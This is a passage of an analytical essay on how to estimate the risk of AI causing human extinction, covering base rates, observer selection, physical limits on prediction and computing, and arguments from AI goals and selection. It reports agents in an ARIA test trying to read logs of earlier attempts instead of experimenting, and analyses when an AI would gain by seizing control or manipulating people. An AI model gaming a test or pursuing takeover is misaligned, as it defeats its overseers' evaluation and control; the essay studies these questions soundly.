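If the smaller estimate were ten times lower, the arithmetic mean would still be 25%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1%. The largest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, whereas a very small estimate can greatly lower a geometric mean. The species estimates run from zero to 67%, so after the adjustment to 50 years their arithmetic mean is 6.69% and their geometric mean is 0.524%, a thirteenfold difference. Another part of the document gives 8.24% and 0.907%, a ninefold difference.

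A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the lowest other estimate. Very small estimates distort the mean nearly as much. One of the 16 yearly estimates for known extinction risks is a 1 in 10^660 chance that the vacuum of space collapses. With equal weights, that estimate alone would pull the geometric mean of the class below 1 in 10^40, even though it is irrelevant to the risk of pandemics or nuclear war.

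Which average is better depends on why the estimates differ. The geometric mean is reasonable for pooling forecasts from several people who have each considered all the evidence. But most of the 17 species estimates differ because they rest on competing assumptions about which class AI belongs to. If there is a 50% chance that humans are the right comparison and a 50% chance that primates are, the rules of probability give the arithmetic mean, 25%. The 6.69% is therefore easier to defend than the 0.524%, but it still depends on the weights, which amount to someone's opinion about which class is right.

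### Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. But an estimate of exactly zero would be absurd, whether the record covers eight inventions or 80. Statisticians avoid this by starting with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before they look at the record.

The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They work roughly like imaginary earlier cases, a of them with the event and b without it. After n real cases without the event, the estimated rate is

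a / (a + b + n)

Freitas-Groff uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior, which gives 0.5/(n + 1). An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, uses Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally plausible at the start. It gives 1/(n + 2). For 80 threatening inventions and no extinctions:

- The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/81, or about 0.62%.
- Laplace's rule gives 1/82, or about 1.22%.

The second estimate is almost twice the first, although both use the same record. Both priors give extinction a 50% chance before anyone has invented anything, which is very pessimistic. A prior of 1%, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, would give 0.01/81, or about 0.012%. With no extinctions in the record, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, so the starting assumption matters as much as it did at the beginning. Freitas-Groff accepts that the extinction estimates depend heavily on the prior and suggests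 treating them as upper bounds.

The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one case. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that might have seemed capable of causing something like extinction. Counting them one by one gives the lowest estimate for this class, 0.61%, and implies 81 inventions. Grouping the same inventions into distinct categories gives 5%, about eight times as high, and implies nine categories.

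A more cautious approach is to find the highest rate that would not make the record surprising. If each of 80 inventions had a 5.6% chance of causing extinction, people would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. This calculation needs no prior and makes a rate of 20% or 50% per invention look very unlikely. A forecaster must still assume that the inventions carried similar and independent risks and, to apply the limit to AI, that AI is no more dangerous than the others.

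### Nobody records an extinction

Counting the inventions that people survived also understates the risk, because nobody could have counted one that killed everyone. Suppose 1,000 worlds each make 80 threatening inventions, and each invention has a 5% chance of killing everyone. People would survive in only about 17 of those worlds. They would all have seen 80 inventions and no extinctions. Using the Jeffreys prior, they would estimate the risk per invention at 0.62%, about an eighth of the true risk.

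This is an observer selection effect, which arises because only some histories leave anyone to study them. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that observers will always find that their own species has survived so far. They were considering whether a physics experiment or a cosmic accident could destroy the Earth, so they looked for evidence that does not depend on our survival. They used the fact that the Earth formed late compared with other habitable planets. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. There is no similar evidence about AI, because astronomers have found no other civilisations that might have built it.

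The effect also distorts the record of disasters that only sometimes kill everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to argue that observers tend to underestimate such risks. Suppose a disaster strikes 500 of 1,000 worlds and only one in ten of those survives. That leaves 500 worlds that escaped the disaster and 50 that lived through it. Only 9% of the surviving worlds have the disaster in their past, although its true chance was 50%.

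*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the natural risk of extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, since even that rate would have given humans only a 10% chance.

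Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested how much observer selection could weaken these limits. In one model, a species becomes able to study its own past through a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible. The limits change by less than a factor of two, however rare that event is. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that became observers would have done so unusually early, and they would look back on a much shorter history than humans do.

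A long history is not reassuring if becoming an observer takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, because every observer would then have a long history, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed time implausible because chance plays a part in almost all biological and cultural change.

It is less implausible for inventions. Nobody could ask about superhuman AI before people had developed electricity, computers and much of modern science, and a society that develops all these probably makes many dangerous things too. Everyone who asks the question may therefore see a long run of harmless inventions, which would make that run weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The limits on natural risk don't help here either, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that nobody can give a similar guarantee for risks that our ancestors did not face.

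### Counting smaller catastrophes

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt avoids a count of zero by choosing a less extreme outcome. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were epidemics, wars or famines. The rate is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so it is about 0.2% a year for events that kill at least 10%. This gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

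Steinhardt doesn't extend the pattern to the death of everyone. Doing so would give a probability of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, we would expect about 40 extinctions in humanity's 200,000 years. The pattern must therefore break down somewhere between a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills everybody, and the record does not show where.

Freitas-Groff had the same difficulty with AI incidents. The calculation fits curves to the death tolls of past incidents to estimate the chance of one that kills eight billion people. A normal distribution, or bell curve, gives a chance of zero. A Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional enormous events, gives up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of how well they fitted the data, and Freitas-Groff considers this class of incidents uninformative about extinction.

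Steinhardt observes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe by his definition, so he argues that being new is not enough to make AI dangerous. He then finds that many causes of past catastrophes and extinctions could copy themselves, as germs do, or coordinate in large groups, as armies do. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, and developers can train them to work together. He therefore expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5%.

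Steinhardt's approach comes closer to meeting Hesse's causal requirement than an average over classes does, because it looks for the features that produced the outcomes. But only the 5% comes from counting wars and famines, and the 10 points he adds for AI are his own judgement. His total also can't be compared directly with Freitas-Groff's extinction figures, since it covers 25 years and concerns the death of a tenth of humanity.

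### Whether any class is informative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policy should not rest on such estimates. They say a past rate is useful only if the new case will arise from a process similar to the one that produced the past cases. Coin tosses meet this condition almost perfectly. Car accidents meet it well enough for insurers, whose estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they count. Political events such as a country leaving the euro are harder to classify, and human extinction caused by AI is even less like anything in the record.

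Narayanan and Kapoor think people don't know whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether humans would lose control of it. In their view, animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about either. They make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate the rate of huge ones that nobody has seen. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event, whereas losing control of AI would also depend on technological progress and on what governments do.

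Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such estimates, because a government that burdens people owes them a justification. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt companies and users who benefit from open models. They also doubt that a good forecasting record can supply the missing justification. They do not object to the estimates as academic work, and they accept that past events can offer qualitative lessons.

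Freitas-Groff had already answered a similar complaint, that people can pick any reference class they like. Some classes are more plausible than others, and even a wide range of results shows which classes someone has to rely on to reach a very high or very low probability. Only one class, the share of megafauna that died out after humans arrived, supports a probability of extinction above 50%. But the results are high enough that a forecaster can't use history to dismiss the risk as negligible.

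The reply works against people who claim history supports their number. It does not show that the true probability lies inside the range, because AI may differ from every class in a way that matters. It also doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since the fate of animals can't show how often people would lose control of an AI they had built. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90%, or at one in a million, could still be right, but they would need to argue from how AI systems will work and how people will manage them.

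## Arguments from the physics of information

Physical laws apply to every agent, so a limit derived from them doesn't depend on past cases or a reference class. People have drawn two conclusions about superintelligence from the physics and mathematics of information. One is that no agent can know or compute certain things, which might give humans some protection. The other is that a superintelligence would keep humans alive because it could learn things from them that it could not learn any other way.

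### How chaos limits prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could work out the whole future from the present state of the world. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that such an intellect would need perfect measurements, which nobody can make. Small measurement errors usually matter little, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially.

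Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles in each time step. An initial error of size e grows to 2ⁿe after n steps, so the forecast stays within an error of d for log₂(d/e) steps. To see ten steps further, a forecaster has to start with an error 1,024 (2¹⁰) times smaller, which requires ten more bits (binary digits) of measurement. Seeing twenty steps further requires a measurement about a million times as precise.

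Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly prediction errors grow as a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have radius R = 2 cm and stand at least L = 5 cm apart. If the ball hits a disk slightly away from the expected spot, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error grows on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R = 5. The table shows how long a prediction could stay accurate at best.

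| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 12 |

Measuring the ball's position to within an atom instead of a millimetre is ten million times as precise, but it makes only ten more bounces predictable. Heninger argues that nobody can predict much further, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Greater intelligence would not help, since the calculation is already simple geometry. The essay *AI Needs Us?* cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires accounting for outside forces as small as the gravity of a person standing by the table.

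Such limits are harder to establish for messier systems. Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast specific weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model. They tested it with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the model's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather, some skill lasted for 33 days.

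Fitting a forecast to known weather may correct faults in the model as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into a different model, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. But forecasts fitted to just the first 14 days stayed more accurate than ordinary ones until about day 30, so the method did more than reproduce the weather it was fitted to. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions before the weather happens.

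The limit for pinball follows from the shape of the disks and the size of atoms. The two-week limit for weather was an estimate from a model, and it may be too low by half. Claims that people or economies are unpredictable in principle are more like the weather limit, because nobody has equations for people or economies as reliable as those for a bouncing ball.

### How much computing physics allows

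In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. This is because, under the laws of physics, two different pasts cannot lead to exactly the same present. If a computer resets a bit to 0, some trace of whether it was 0 or 1 must remain, and that trace ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) puts the energy use of modern computers at about a billion times more.

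The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure that *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses to show how inefficient AI hardware still is. At Landauer's limit, 20 watts is enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. A machine would not need to reach that limit to match human thought, because brains already produce it on 20 watts. A one-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million machines as efficient as a brain.

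Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and so are not subject to the limit.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd uses quantum mechanics to derive a limit on computing speed. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Lloyd applies this limit to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. By E = mc², its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory could hold about 10³¹ bits. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total speed. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach these limits, because nearly all of an ordinary computer's energy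 is in the mass of its parts and isn't available for computation.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates of the computing power needed to do what a brain does. They range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ arithmetic operations a second, and the highest is for simulating the random motion of molecules. Even at the highest estimate, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could run tens of millions of brains if each arithmetic operation took one elementary step. Each takes many, so the number would be lower. But most of the other estimates are at least 10¹⁸ times smaller than the highest.

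### Whether these limits would protect humans

Landauer's and Lloyd's limits are too far above human ability to protect people from a much more capable agent. Chaos is a more promising source of protection, because it sets some limits close to what humans can already do. AI Impacts illustrates the difference such limits make with three games. Most people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly as children, so a superintelligence could not play it better. In chess, computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, chaos prevents any player from planning more than a few bounces ahead. A superintelligence would have a large advantage only where there is room to improve on human performance, as in chess.

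Chaos does rule out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building tiny machines to kill everyone. No agent could plan such a chain, because at least one step would be unpredictable.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more broadly that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, because long-term ones depend on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that humans helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because finding good rules of thumb takes skill and humans do badly at many things that are not inherently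 unpredictable. Another explanation for the Swedish data is that chief executives need charm as well as intelligence.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos would often imply that humans cannot plan either. Chaos would prevent a takeover only if humans had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, leaving few for a more intelligent agent to discover, which is hard to believe while science is still advancing. To take over, an agent also needs only to predict better than its opponents. Pizarro, for example, captured the Inca ruler despite knowing very little about the empire.

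### Steering instead of predicting

An agent can often control something without being able to predict it far ahead. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, so they rarely depend on how it bounces between the disks. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* commented that control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that only a genius could handle.

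The mathematics of control shows why steering is easier than predicting. Suppose an object is within 1 cm of its target, and its distance from the target doubles every second. After one second it is within 2 cm. A sensor then reports only whether the object is to the left or right of the target, which is one bit. The controller pushes it 1 cm back towards the target, so it is within 1 cm again. The controller can repeat this indefinitely.

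*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller can keep such a system within bounds only if its sensors supply information at least as fast as the system's errors grow, which is one bit per step if the errors double each step and about 2.3 bits if they grow fivefold. If the errors double, predicting the system's state 1,000 steps ahead would take a single measurement with 1,000 extra bits of precision, which no instrument could make. Steering the system for 1,000 steps also takes 1,000 bits, but they can come from 1,000 crude measurements.

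Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to use such pushes to control unstable processes. The physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake in 1985, arguing that a small push would only turn one chaotic motion into another. Dubé and Després explain in *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000) how Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke found a method in 1990 that supported von Neumann's idea. A chaotic system keeps passing close to motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The controller waits until the system is near one of these motions, measures how far off it is, and makes a small correction. The corrections shrink as the system gets closer. Experiments soon confirmed that the method works.

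These successes mostly involve systems with few variables. Steering the weather is still speculative. One proposal is to run many slightly different forecasts and use the difference between the best and the worst to decide where to intervene. According to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), no known published work had tried this in a realistic simulation of the atmosphere.

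Steering also has limits that intelligence cannot remove. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that, for each bit of information a controller gathers about a system, it can reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could have without looking. An agent with poor sensors therefore has limited control, however well it thinks. The agent must also keep observing and correcting the system. In the example above, an object left alone 1 cm from its target would be more than 10 metres away after ten seconds.

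In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader pointed out that agents, unlike a pinball, can correct for an outside influence before it grows, and can make themselves harder to predict by basing decisions on random numbers. Humans therefore have some practical defences, such as limiting what an AI system measures and what it can act on, and cutting its connections. These defences depend on people noticing the influence in time, and on the AI having no other way to influence them.

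AI Impacts suggested that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, with errors growing noticeably in less than a second. An exact copy of a brain would therefore soon behave differently from the original, so an AI could not rehearse a conversation on the copy and count on the person to respond the same way. Readers replied that ordinary manipulators succeed without such a copy. A confidence trickster needs to know that some people will respond to flattery or fear, not the exact words they will say. The trickster can also watch how a victim reacts and change approach. AI Impacts proposed looking at how well the most skilled human manipulators do, but had not done so.

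### How much an agent can learn from little data

Information theory also supports the opposite view, that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from data that tells humans very little. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. Stars begin to flicker at one bit a second, and after about seven weeks astronomers have 4,194,304 bits. They work out that the pattern is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive, ten years apart, and physicists infer laws of motion from them. The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid aliens who are running the human world as a simulation. By the time three days have passed for the aliens, humans have learned their psychology, gained access to their internet and tricked one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines.

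Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available data. The story's best-known claim is that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Even within this limit, twenty bits could pick out one possibility in a million, and a photograph contains millions of bits.

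A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that an agent could learn nothing about gravity from most of those bits. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't visibly move toward each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with several billion times that force. To explain the fall by gravity, an agent would have to assume an enormous mass outside the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

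General relativity is even harder to infer. Astronomers tested it during an eclipse by measuring how much the Sun bends starlight, which is less than a thousandth of a degree. To illustrate the problem, titotal showed readers a picture of an apple and another of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

Part of this disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. An agent could easily list general relativity among the theories worth considering, because the theory's equations are short. After three frames, though, it would have no good reason to prefer general relativity to simpler theories, and it needs to know which theory is right before it can build anything that depends on that theory. Yudkowsky's own rule supports this, since a bit unconnected with a quantity carries no information about it. On the narrower question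 of the apple, titotal has the better argument.

In a contest inspired by the story, the organiser posted a file of numbers produced by a hidden rule and gave readers two weeks to find the rule. They found it in two days. According to *Alien message contest solution*, the organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy, because the file used a standard number format and included everything the rule had produced. Real observations usually show only a small part of a much larger system.

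ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems could also experiment. ARIA, a British research funding agency, created five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike the laws on Earth. AI agents had up to 24 hours to use simulated instruments. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in the worlds based on physics, ecology and genetics. ARIA did not deduct points for wrong rules, so the scores may overstate the agents' ability. But scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and newer models may do better. Some agents also tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of experimenting, until ARIA blocked their access.

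For contact with AI, the case of the apple matters less than the need for experiments. An AI trained on human writing does not have to rediscover gravity, and titotal agrees that no real system would be as short of data as the one in the argument. But to go beyond what humans have already measured, an AI would need laboratories and time, and people could notice what it was doing. This slows down plans that depend on new physics or new materials, but not plans that use existing knowledge.

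### The argument that humans are worth keeping as data

*AI Needs Us?* uses the limits on prediction to argue that a superintelligence would not destroy humanity. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence will want to learn as much as possible.
2. Human lives and societies are too complex to compress into a shorter description or to predict by a shortcut.
3. It can therefore learn what there is to know about humans only by observing real ones.
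4. So it will keep humans alive.

Another version tries to extend the conclusion to an AI with almost any goal. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might someday meet a rival AI from another star, and anything it had learned could help it win. It would also leave humans alone, because interfering with them would spoil the data. Supporters point out that people sterilise Mars probes and keep outsiders away from some isolated peoples.

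The second premise combines Kolmogorov complexity and computational irreducibility. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results. A process is computationally irreducible, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, if the only way to find out what it will do is to run every step. High complexity and irreducibility don't always occur together. Some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule, have a very short program but no known shortcut for predicting what they will do.

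Neither incompressibility nor irreducibility means that the original has to survive. An agent can store incompressible data in a long record and run a copy of an irreducible process step by step. Chaos doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the original either. A copy of a person would soon behave differently from the original, so only the original can show what that person will do next, but an agent would need to know that only if the person were still around to affect its plans. For learning how people in general behave, a copy that diverges from the original is as good as another person.

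A more basic problem is that random noise, such as the endless clicks from a piece of radioactive material, cannot be compressed, yet there is almost nothing to learn from it. Data is worth studying for its patterns, which are the part that can be compressed. If humans are like noise, an AI would have little to learn from them. To the extent that they show general patterns, it could learn those and keep them without keeping the humans. *AI Needs Us?* answers that rare events, such as an unexpected invention, can make a previously adequate model inadequate. This is a better reason to keep humans, but it depends on their inventiveness rather than their incompressibility.

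An AI could also use the same matter for something more informative. One reader of *AI Needs Us?* pointed out that the only way to know more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible might turn everything, including people, into computers. The essay's author replied that such an AI would prefer to study more complex things, but the argument then has to explain why it would want that particular kind of knowledge. The same reader added that humans were not designed to be interesting, so a superintelligence could probably create something that suited its curiosity better.

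An AI might give up little by keeping humans, which is the best point in the argument's favour. Suppose that an AI could reach 100 billion stars, and that studying humans raised its chance of keeping all those stars by one in a million. With these invented numbers, the study would gain the AI 100,000 stars on average, and sparing the Solar System would lose it one. A slight interest in humans could then be enough to save them. The AI would give up much more by sparing humans early on, when the Earth was its only source of materials and people might still switch it off. Even if the AI gave up little, studying humans would have to be more useful to it than anything else it could do with the planet.

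A small sample of people, rather than all eight billion, might also be enough. Two people's genomes differ at only about one letter in a thousand, so after the first few thousand people, each new genome adds little. Cultures vary more, but an AI could record them in books, films and measurements of living brains. Another reader suggested that an AI would need some real humans to check its simulations against, but only until the simulations were accurate.

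*AI Needs Us?* borrows another objection to simulations from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation detailed enough to predict people might contain conscious people, and ending it would then kill them. This would matter only to an AI that objected to killing people, and such an AI would already have a reason to spare the originals. Whether future systems will care about people, or want knowledge for its own sake, depends on how developers build and train them.

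An AI that kept humans for study might also not leave them free. It might watch from a distance to get clean data, as the extraterrestrials do in the Zoo Hypothesis, but observation alone is a poor way to find causes. As titotal says about gravity, scientists have to isolate one variable at a time, and with humans that would mean controlling how they live. One reader imagined thousands of planets of real people under artificial skies. Humanity would survive in that scenario but would have lost control of its future.

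People have been curious about other species too, and biologists often learn most from animals that live undisturbed. That curiosity has helped create nature reserves and save some species. But many large mammal species are still threatened, mostly because people want the land or the meat more than the knowledge.

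## Arguments from how future AI systems will be built and organised

The laws of physics allow an agent far more capable than people, but they do not determine what it would do. That depends on its goals, on which systems developers and customers choose to keep, and on the other agents it has to deal with. Each of these is the basis of a mechanistic argument about contact with advanced AI. The arguments from goals and from selection predict conflict, while the argument from bargaining predicts that the two sides could settle. Each argument is a chain of steps, so the way to judge it is to look for the step most likely to fail.

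### From goals to conflict

The argument from goals relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. More money, energy and influence help with almost any goal, and a switched-off agent can achieve hardly anything. Two agents can therefore clash even if their goals look compatible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two will still compete if there is too little energy for both projects.

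Before criticising the case for expecting disaster, Grace sets it out in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are useful to their owners, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent goals may have reason to make them consistent.
2. Their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values or how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably, and instrumental convergence makes most other goals dangerous.
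3. Such systems will be able to take control from people, either rapidly or by slowly gathering power.

Many of Grace's objections concern matters of degree, such as how goal-directed AI systems will be. A utility maximiser always takes the action that it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, so it has a reason to control anything that affects the score. No real system can do all the calculation this requires. A thermostat pushes the temperature towards a target and has no use for wider control. Grace imagines a series of ever more capable thermostats, ending with one that rebuilds the house, buys research and founds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Disaster follows only if AI systems are near that end of the series, and customers may prefer ones nearer the middle, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success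 in unforeseen ways.

A system that tries to make its goals consistent may not succeed either. Grace describes one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that something is wrong and decides to value oranges and pears equally. Its preferences remain circular because it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

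Grace thought in 2022 that the danger might not appear if customers mostly wanted systems that turn one thing into another, such as text into pictures, without pursuing goals. Demand has instead moved towards systems that do pursue goals. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes AI agents that work together as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance. But an agent that writes code all day is still far from the mining empire, so the objection about degree still applies.

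Even an agent with a firm goal may have no use for world domination. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might help a little, but it would be an absurdly expensive way to find a partner. A simple inequality captures the comparison. Suppose an AI fully achieves its goal if it takes control, achieves a share s of it by cooperating with people, and achieves nothing if it tries to take control and fails. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the AI does better by trying only when

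p > s

An AI that wants to run one warehouse well might get 95% of what it wants by cooperating, so it would need a better than 95% chance of success to gain from trying to take control. An AI that wants as many warehouses as possible might get almost nothing by cooperating, compared with what it could build if it controlled the Earth, so even a 1% chance could be enough. The argument from goals is therefore strongest for open-ended goals and much weaker for goals with a limited size or a near deadline. Grace notes that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to pay for AI that does. But greater capability raises the chance of success, so a goal that is harmless in a weak system may not be harmless in a strong one.

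### Learning values from examples

A powerful agent with open-ended goals is no threat if it wants roughly what people want. People disagree about values, and Grace suggests that an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to other people. AI systems learn from examples, so they might well end up within that range. For example, image generators almost never leave the nose out of a face, even though nobody gave them a list of facial features.

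Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares natural selection with gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. They argue that the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, was too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors had to look honest long before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe, and the simplest way to make people look honest was to make some of them care about honesty. Gradient descent has room to store a huge number of separate patterns for what to say in each situation, so it doesn't need the simple solution as much. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and can likewise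 learn to imitate friendliness without being friendly.

This is a good reply to the example of the faces. An image generator only has to make the right pictures, but two AI systems can give the same answers throughout training for different reasons and then act differently in a new situation. However, Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for thinking that training need not produce real friendliness don't show that it will produce hostility. Natural selection also gave people jealousy and a taste for dominance, and training need not reproduce those either. Developers can reward honesty directly, whereas natural selection favoured it only when it helped people leave descendants.

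Grace also objects that the argument would apply equally well to corporations. They pursue profit rather than human welfare and can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to end the world. One can answer that corporations consist of people, are not very clever, or pursue conflicting goals, but anyone who says this has to explain why AI lacks these limits. Dependence on people is probably the most important limit. To poison a river, a company needs some employees to do it and others to keep quiet, while a company run by AI systems might need neither. Grace concludes that catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

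### Selection and domestication

Competition might also make AI systems dangerous by repeatedly favouring the dangerous ones. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made this argument in 2023 in *Natural Selection Favors AI over Humans*. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, explain that it relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and multiply, and offspring inherit them. AI systems meet all three conditions because the systems vary, developers and customers keep some and drop others, and new systems take features from successful old ones. In nature this process usually produces selfish creatures. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand decisions to whichever AI agents best help them beat their rivals, and expects those agents to be deceptive and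 power-seeking, with few moral constraints.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. They argue that the outcome depends on whether anyone directs the selection. To make this precise, they use the "Darwinian spaces" of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Each dimension of the space is a feature of an evolving population, and a population can be close to textbook Darwinian evolution on some dimensions and far from it on others.

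| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian evolution | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | Blind | Directed by developers, customers and regulators |

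The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Domestication means only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want. It does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs and could build AI weapons.

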